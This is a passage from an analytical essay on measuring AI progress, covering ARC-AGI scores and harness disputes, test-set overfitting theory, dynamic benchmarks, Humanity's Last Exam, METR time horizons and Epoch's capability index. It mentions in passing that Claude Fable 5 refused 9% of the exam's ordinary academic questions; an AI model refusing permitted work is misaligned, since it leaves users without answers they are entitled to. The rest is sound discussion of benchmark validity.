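The question of practice came up publicly in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. The model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. In the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called o3's result a "step-function increase" and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

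The Foundation first estimated that the higher-scoring run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, then raised the estimate to perhaps $30,000 in the spring of 2025. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. If the definition of intelligence included computing costs, o3 would have scored very poorly. Chollet's 2019 formula counts only information, but he said in his post on o3 that cost mattered too.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus thought this made the comparison with people unfair, since people solve the puzzles without such training. Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further tuning for ARC. The Foundation publishes the training puzzles so that systems can learn the core knowledge they need. These are good answers to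 an accusation of cheating, but they don't show how much the training helped, because the Foundation had not tested a version of o3 that hadn't trained on the puzzles.

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud made a broader objection in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025). They argue that anyone can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and that o3 did this with enormous computing power. Most problems outside the test can't be solved this way, they say, because people can't try out solutions in advance and nobody supplies the operations. Chollet similarly guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, but he was more impressed by it.

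Their description of the grid puzzles is fair, since a solver can check any number of rules against the examples without penalty. It fits ARC-AGI-3 less well, because a player there has to use moves to learn how a game works. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level, which blind trial and error can hardly explain. The model may still have searched heavily in its reasoning, but it first had to work out the rules that made such a search possible.

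OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the Foundation tested it again. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low setting and 53% at medium, lower than the preview. Nobody can say how much of the drop came from not having practised the puzzles, because the model had changed in other ways too. OpenAI told the Foundation that the public model had not trained on ARC data, but also that it was a different model, used less computing power at every setting, and was tuned for chat. Some people still took the drop as proof that the preview's score had come from practice.

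General-purpose models can now solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), lists five models from two companies at 97.5% or more. These models weren't built for ARC, though they may well have trained on many similar puzzles.

### What counts as the system

In 2026 the debate shifted to the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and how it receives the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported a score of 38.3% on the public games after the company changed two settings.

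The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning from move to move and had the model summarize old material. Because the model no longer had to start over, it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes).

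OpenAI considers these settings part of the system, since it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products. The Foundation wanted to use the same plain harness for everyone so that differences in score would come from the models. Chollet responded with a compromise, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report them and the cost, but admits this makes companies harder to compare.

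By September the Foundation was reporting both kinds of result. In its standard harness a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize and Faisal give these scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
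| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Since there was so little private reasoning to preserve, much of the gain probably came from a fuller record of the game.

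Constantin's title goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games with the same two settings, so most of the difference between that and Astra's 99.9% must come from the model. Preserving a model's memory also gives it no information about the games. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would probably do badly too, and not only for lack of intelligence. The 99.9% is therefore a fair result for Astra as customers use it. But OpenAI's launch page lists it beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions only in a footnote that Astra had the better harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

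In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness built for ARC-AGI-3. It has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. The team reran any game with a score below 80, using another model or setting, and kept the better score. Several other harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reach 99% or 100%. All these results are on the public games, which developers can study as long as they like.

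Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a stronger case for general tools. Its harness gave Claude Opus 5 a log of the game, file search and the ability to run scripts, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. Strands compares its score with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games. Models do seem to be starting to use these methods on their own. In tests, the Foundation saw Astra turn unfamiliar games into logical rules and invent its own shorthand for planning, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues had made earlier models do.

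None of this settled whether Astra was AGI. Constantin writes that OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. OpenAI says on its launch page that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and is the world's most intelligent model, but doesn't call it AGI there. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the scores don't establish whether Astra meets that standard.

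OpenAI's other figures show uneven gains between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Success on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4%, and on a test of scientific work at the command line from 22.4% to 64.6%. But a broad index by the firm Artificial Analysis rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 evidently doesn't bring a similar gain on every other test.

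### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell would also want to know how a system got its answers. She co-wrote a 2025 study with Beger, Yi and colleagues that was first titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* Now titled *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, it separates performance, meaning the score, from competence, meaning the ability the test is supposed to measure. A system can score high without having that ability, or have it and still score low.

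The study uses ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Testing each concept in many variations helps show whether a solver has grasped it. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91% right, the winning program from the first ARC competition 52%, and GPT-4 25%.

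Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models received the grids as numbers, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People, who saw pictures, got 73% on a single attempt. When the models received pictures instead, none got above 6% at the same setting, though o3 reached 29.2% when it could run Python code.

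The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule expressed the intended idea, fit the examples for an unintended reason, or did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and pick the one with the second-lowest code number. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, so recolouring the row could make the rule fail.

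When the grids were given as numbers, even the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, and they often relied on narrower patterns like Claude's. When the grids were given as pictures, a substantial share of the models' rules expressed the intended idea, even though the models struggled to draw the right grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability in text and understated it in images. A model's stated rule might not reflect how it solved a puzzle, but the rule matched its answer in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

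For Mitchell, a high score shows that a system can produce the right grids, but not that it has the humanlike abstractions ARC was meant to test. She and her co-authors don't call the unintended rules incorrect, but they want machines to share human concepts, partly because people will have to work with those machines.

A machine doesn't need to use the same rule as a human to count as general, though there is good reason to care whether it does. If it solved every new puzzle with concepts no person had thought of, it would be strange to deny that it could generalize. Claude's rule about code numbers is bad because it would stop working on a recoloured grid, and it would be just as bad if people used it. Generality depends on whether a rule keeps working on new cases, and researchers can test that without deciding whether the rule is humanlike.

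*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24% of the puzzles. If the best model's mistakes were random, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. If it got either all or none of each puzzle's grids right, it would get all ten right on about 63%. The result lies in between, which suggests that the models often use a rule that works for only some of the grids, or apply a correct rule inconsistently.

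The test covered only openly available models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, so frontier models may be more consistent. Running the same test on frontier models, with every grid also recoloured, would check their generality better than asking whether they describe the rules as people do.

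## The case for keeping a test fixed, and the other ways to track progress

Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep a test set hidden and use it only once, because reuse can make its results unreliable. Machine learning researchers instead published their test sets online and competed on the same items for years. Later checks found that the best-known tests still ranked systems in nearly the right order. This is the best argument for keeping a test fixed, though defenders of fixed tests sometimes claim more than the evidence supports.

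### How reuse can spoil a test

A test set is a sample of the items its makers could have written. A system that solves 70 of 100 hidden items might solve 62% or 78% of all the possible items. People want to know this percentage, which is the system's true accuracy. The more systems someone tests, the more likely one of them is to score well above its true accuracy by chance.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard guarantee. For one system, the probability that its score on n items misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k systems chosen in advance, the probability that any of them misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

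$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 systems and δ = 0.05, every score is within about 25 percentage points of the truth if the test has 100 items, and within about 1 point if it has 50,000. The number of systems matters much less than the number of items. Even for a single system, 100 items only guarantee a score within 14 points of the truth.

The guarantee no longer holds once developers look at a score, change something and try again. They may then fit their systems to the quirks of that test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. In an extreme case, someone facing 100 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 sets of random answers, keep the sets that score above 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would score about 70% on this test and 50% on any new one. When Blum and Hardt tried a deliberate attack on the scoring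 method of Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, the method quickly became less accurate as the number of submissions grew.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less feedback. It shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it shows. With a margin of one point, a team whose best is 70% would see 70% again after scoring 70.6%, so it couldn't tell whether its last change had helped a little or hurt. In the worst case, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies an ordinary leaderboard's error by ten and the Ladder's by only about 1.3. But the Ladder estimates only the best score so far, not the scores of weaker entries.

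### What happened on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

ImageNet tests whether a system can name what is in a photograph, and CIFAR-10 does the same with tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both after almost a decade of heavy use. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Then they tested models from the whole period on the old and new sets.

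Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a model that scored 90% on the old set scored about 79% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% scored about 88%, so a five-point lead grew to more than eight points. If the later models had mainly learned the quirks of the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk.

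When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, copying the original procedure as closely as they could, the best model's score fell from 83% to 72%. They think the new pictures were a little harder. When they chose only the easiest candidate pictures, the models got nearly their old scores back. The models' rankings stayed stable even though their scores were sensitive to the choice of pictures.

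*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows competitors their scores on one part during the contest, and uses the other part for the final result. A team that has overfitted should do better on the first part than on the second. Kaggle usually splits the items at random, so harder new items don't complicate the comparison.

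The two scores matched closely in most competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, five had noticeably larger gaps. One of these had an improper split, and the other four had very little test data. The public part of one had only 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

So overfitting, though a real danger in theory, was small in practice, at least on big tests. One likely reason is that researchers already behave a bit like the Ladder, since they tend to build on changes that clearly helped and forget the rest. Having many possible answers per item also makes overfitting harder.

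### Why the defence is weaker for language models

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, acknowledges the common complaint that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially compared with people. In a preview of the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. The most striking evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

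Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models. The earlier models were all trained on the same data, whereas a language model is trained on much of the internet, and nobody outside the company that built it knows how much of that data resembled the test. Hardt and two colleagues showed that giving every model the same training on the test task before evaluation can correct for this.

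The other difficulty is that language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the organizers add up each model's ranks. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Then two weak models enter that lose to both on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A now has 6 and B still has 5, so B leads, although neither has changed. Hardt says that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive a ranking must be to such irrelevant changes. This is a problem for measuring general intelligence, which requires diverse tasks.

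A perfectly stable ranking would show that some quality persists from one sample of items to the next, but not that this quality is general intelligence. For many purposes that is enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that benchmark-driven research won its first Nobel Prize in 2024, for predicting protein structures. Biologists want to know those structures, so a good score on that test is close to what they want, whereas hardly anyone needs coloured-grid puzzles solved for their own sake.

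ARC-AGI's 85% target and its comparisons with people also depend on percentage scores, which did not hold up in Recht's experiment. A defender of fixed tests can reasonably say that a reused test still shows which of two models is better, but it doesn't follow that the better one has reached human level.

### ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 had the sort of test set that worries statisticians. According to Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 competition, its private set had only 100 puzzles, which hadn't changed since 2019, and four competitions had used them to give feedback. The report estimated that competitors had received about 10,000 scores. For that number, the formula gives a margin of about 25 points either way, before any allowance for adaptive choice. The estimate may be too low, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries.

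That doesn't mean the scores were wrong by 25 points. The random-answer trick wouldn't work on ARC, because a random grid is almost never right, and competitors submitted programs without seeing the private puzzles. The best score on the private set in 2024 was 55.5%, and the best on a separate semi-private set, by a different system that used far more computing power, was 53.6%. The similarity of these scores is mild evidence against severe overfitting. But the test-time training system of Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a larger gap than the 10 points the organizers treated as a sign of overfitting. The public puzzles were probably also easier, so this gap is hard to interpret.

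Copying Recht's experiment would have settled it, by writing 100 new puzzles of the same difficulty and running the old programs on them. ARC-AGI-2 couldn't be used for this because its makers deliberately made it harder. But it did fix the feedback problem, because ARC Prize used 120 puzzles for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result. Going from 100 puzzles to 120 barely helps, since the margin for 10,000 systems only falls from 25 points to 23. Withholding feedback from the final set helps much more, because competitors can't adapt to scores they never see.

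Keeping the test items secret is a separate problem. To test a commercial model, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its semi-private items to the company's computers. Its *ARC Prize Verified* policy requires companies not to keep them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. As another defence, the Foundation releases a new version roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private items have leaked. This check stops working when models get nearly everything right, because the gap then narrows anyway.

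In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that it said gave customers the same privacy as keeping no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The Foundation's *Results* page has scores dated 9 November for a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, on all three versions of the test.

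Leaks and overfitting are good reasons to replace a test's items, but new grid puzzles would have dealt with both. The case for switching to games therefore depends on the Foundation's other reasons, which are that systems can be trained for the format and that grid puzzles don't involve exploration.

### Tests that keep changing

Some benchmarks routinely renew their items. In Dynabench, which researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, people write items to fool a current model, and these items go into the next round. LiveBench regularly adds questions drawn from recent sources such as maths competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each one came out. Testers can then prevent leaks without keeping the problems secret, by using only those published after a model's training data ends.

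LiveCodeBench always tests programming ability in the same format, and it doesn't claim to measure general intelligence. LiveBench covers more subjects, but developers can practise for its question types, as they can for ARC's grids. New items serve their only intended purpose, which is to stop models from memorizing answers.

Writing items to fool a model also has problems. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a simplified Dynabench mathematically. In each round, developers build a model that makes mistakes on at most a small share ε of the current data. People then find the cases the model gets wrong across the whole problem, and the organizers mix those cases into the data for the next round. At the end, the models' answers are combined by vote.

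If developers could build a model that made no mistakes on the data they had, three rounds would eliminate all error. Each model would avoid its predecessors' mistakes, so no two would fail on the same case and a majority vote of the three would always be right. With imperfect models, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to about ε², or from 10% to roughly 1%, ignoring constants. Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds are not guaranteed to lower it.

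Adding a batch of hard cases every round can cause forgetting, because each earlier batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture. Once a batch makes up less than 10% of the data, a model allowed a 10% error rate can fail the whole batch and still pass. Mislabelled items make this worse, because a good model is marked wrong on them and the organizers then collect more of them. Running several such processes and combining their models reduces the error to about ε³, but would be much harder to organize.

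The theorem concerns models that train on the collected data, so it doesn't apply directly to LiveBench or to ARC-AGI. But the worry about forgetting still applies, because testing models only on the newest version of a benchmark could miss a decline on the older tasks. The Foundation reduces this risk by continuing to run many new models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised a related objection in 2021. As Shirali and colleagues summarize it, collecting items that models get wrong fills a test with oddities and leaves out easier cases that a competent system must also handle. Suppose a model answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly and someone builds a test entirely from the other 1%. The model would score zero. The test would help a developer find faults, but the score would greatly understate the model's general ability. ARC-AGI's designers choose tasks that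 are easy for people and hard for machines, so a low score doesn't show how much of ordinary thinking is beyond a machine.

Changing tests also makes progress harder to follow. If one model gets 60% in January and another gets 60% on new questions in June, the second may be better, worse or the same. The organizers can run the January model on the June questions, but only while its developer still offers it. They can also keep some old questions in each new edition so that scores can be compared, though those questions then have time to leak.

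### One very hard exam

Another approach is to write a fixed test so hard that it lasts. Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025, consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields, each with a definite answer. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, which partly explains the low initial scores.

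The best score in that first paper was 8%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives 53% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, even though the model refused 9% of the questions and an older model answered those instead. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. These conditions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but tools and refusals alone can't explain a rise from 8% to 74%.

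The exam hasn't stayed entirely fixed either. Its makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. A test at the edge of expert knowledge is bound to contain some wrong answers, and these matter more as scores rise. If 5% of the answer key were wrong, a perfect expert would score about 95%, and a model that scored higher would probably have learned the mistakes.

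Phan and colleagues said that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, not that it would amount to general intelligence. In Chollet's terms, the exam measures skill, and it can do that well without showing whether a system is generally intelligent.

### Fixing the unit of measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps the same unit of measurement and changes the tasks when it has to. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on their demand scales in much the same way.

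The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR puts it at up to 27 hours for public models and says it doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed new, harder tasks to get the latest figure, because models were succeeding at too many of the old ones. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so either growth has sped up or the change of tasks has affected the comparison.

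An hour of skilled work means roughly the same thing in 2025 and 2026, which makes this trend easier to read than a series of percentages on different tests. But measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would use about 4,000 hours of skilled labour, or two years of full-time work for one person, and the labour needed doubles whenever the horizon does. Tasks of the same length can also differ a great deal. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software may fail at something that takes a person five minutes, and METR presents the horizon as a measure of performance on the kinds of task it tests rather than of general intelligence.

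The research group Epoch AI tries to get a long trend out of tests that other people have already made. Its Capabilities Index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores together:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

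Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model gets 50% on the easier one and a newer model gets 88%, which puts the newer model about two units ahead. On the harder one, the newer model gets 50% and a third model gets 88%, so the third model is about four units ahead of the first, although the two never took the same test. Benchmarks can be replaced as long as enough models take both old and new ones.

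The index deals with saturation and much of the loss of comparability, but it can't correct faults in the benchmark scores. If developers practised for most of the benchmarks, the index will count the practice as ability. It also gives every model a single number, so a model that is excellent at maths and poor at vision could score the same as one that is fairly good at both. The index is useful for tracking how fast performance on existing tests is rising, but, like Humanity's Last Exam, it measures skill and not how efficiently a model acquired it.
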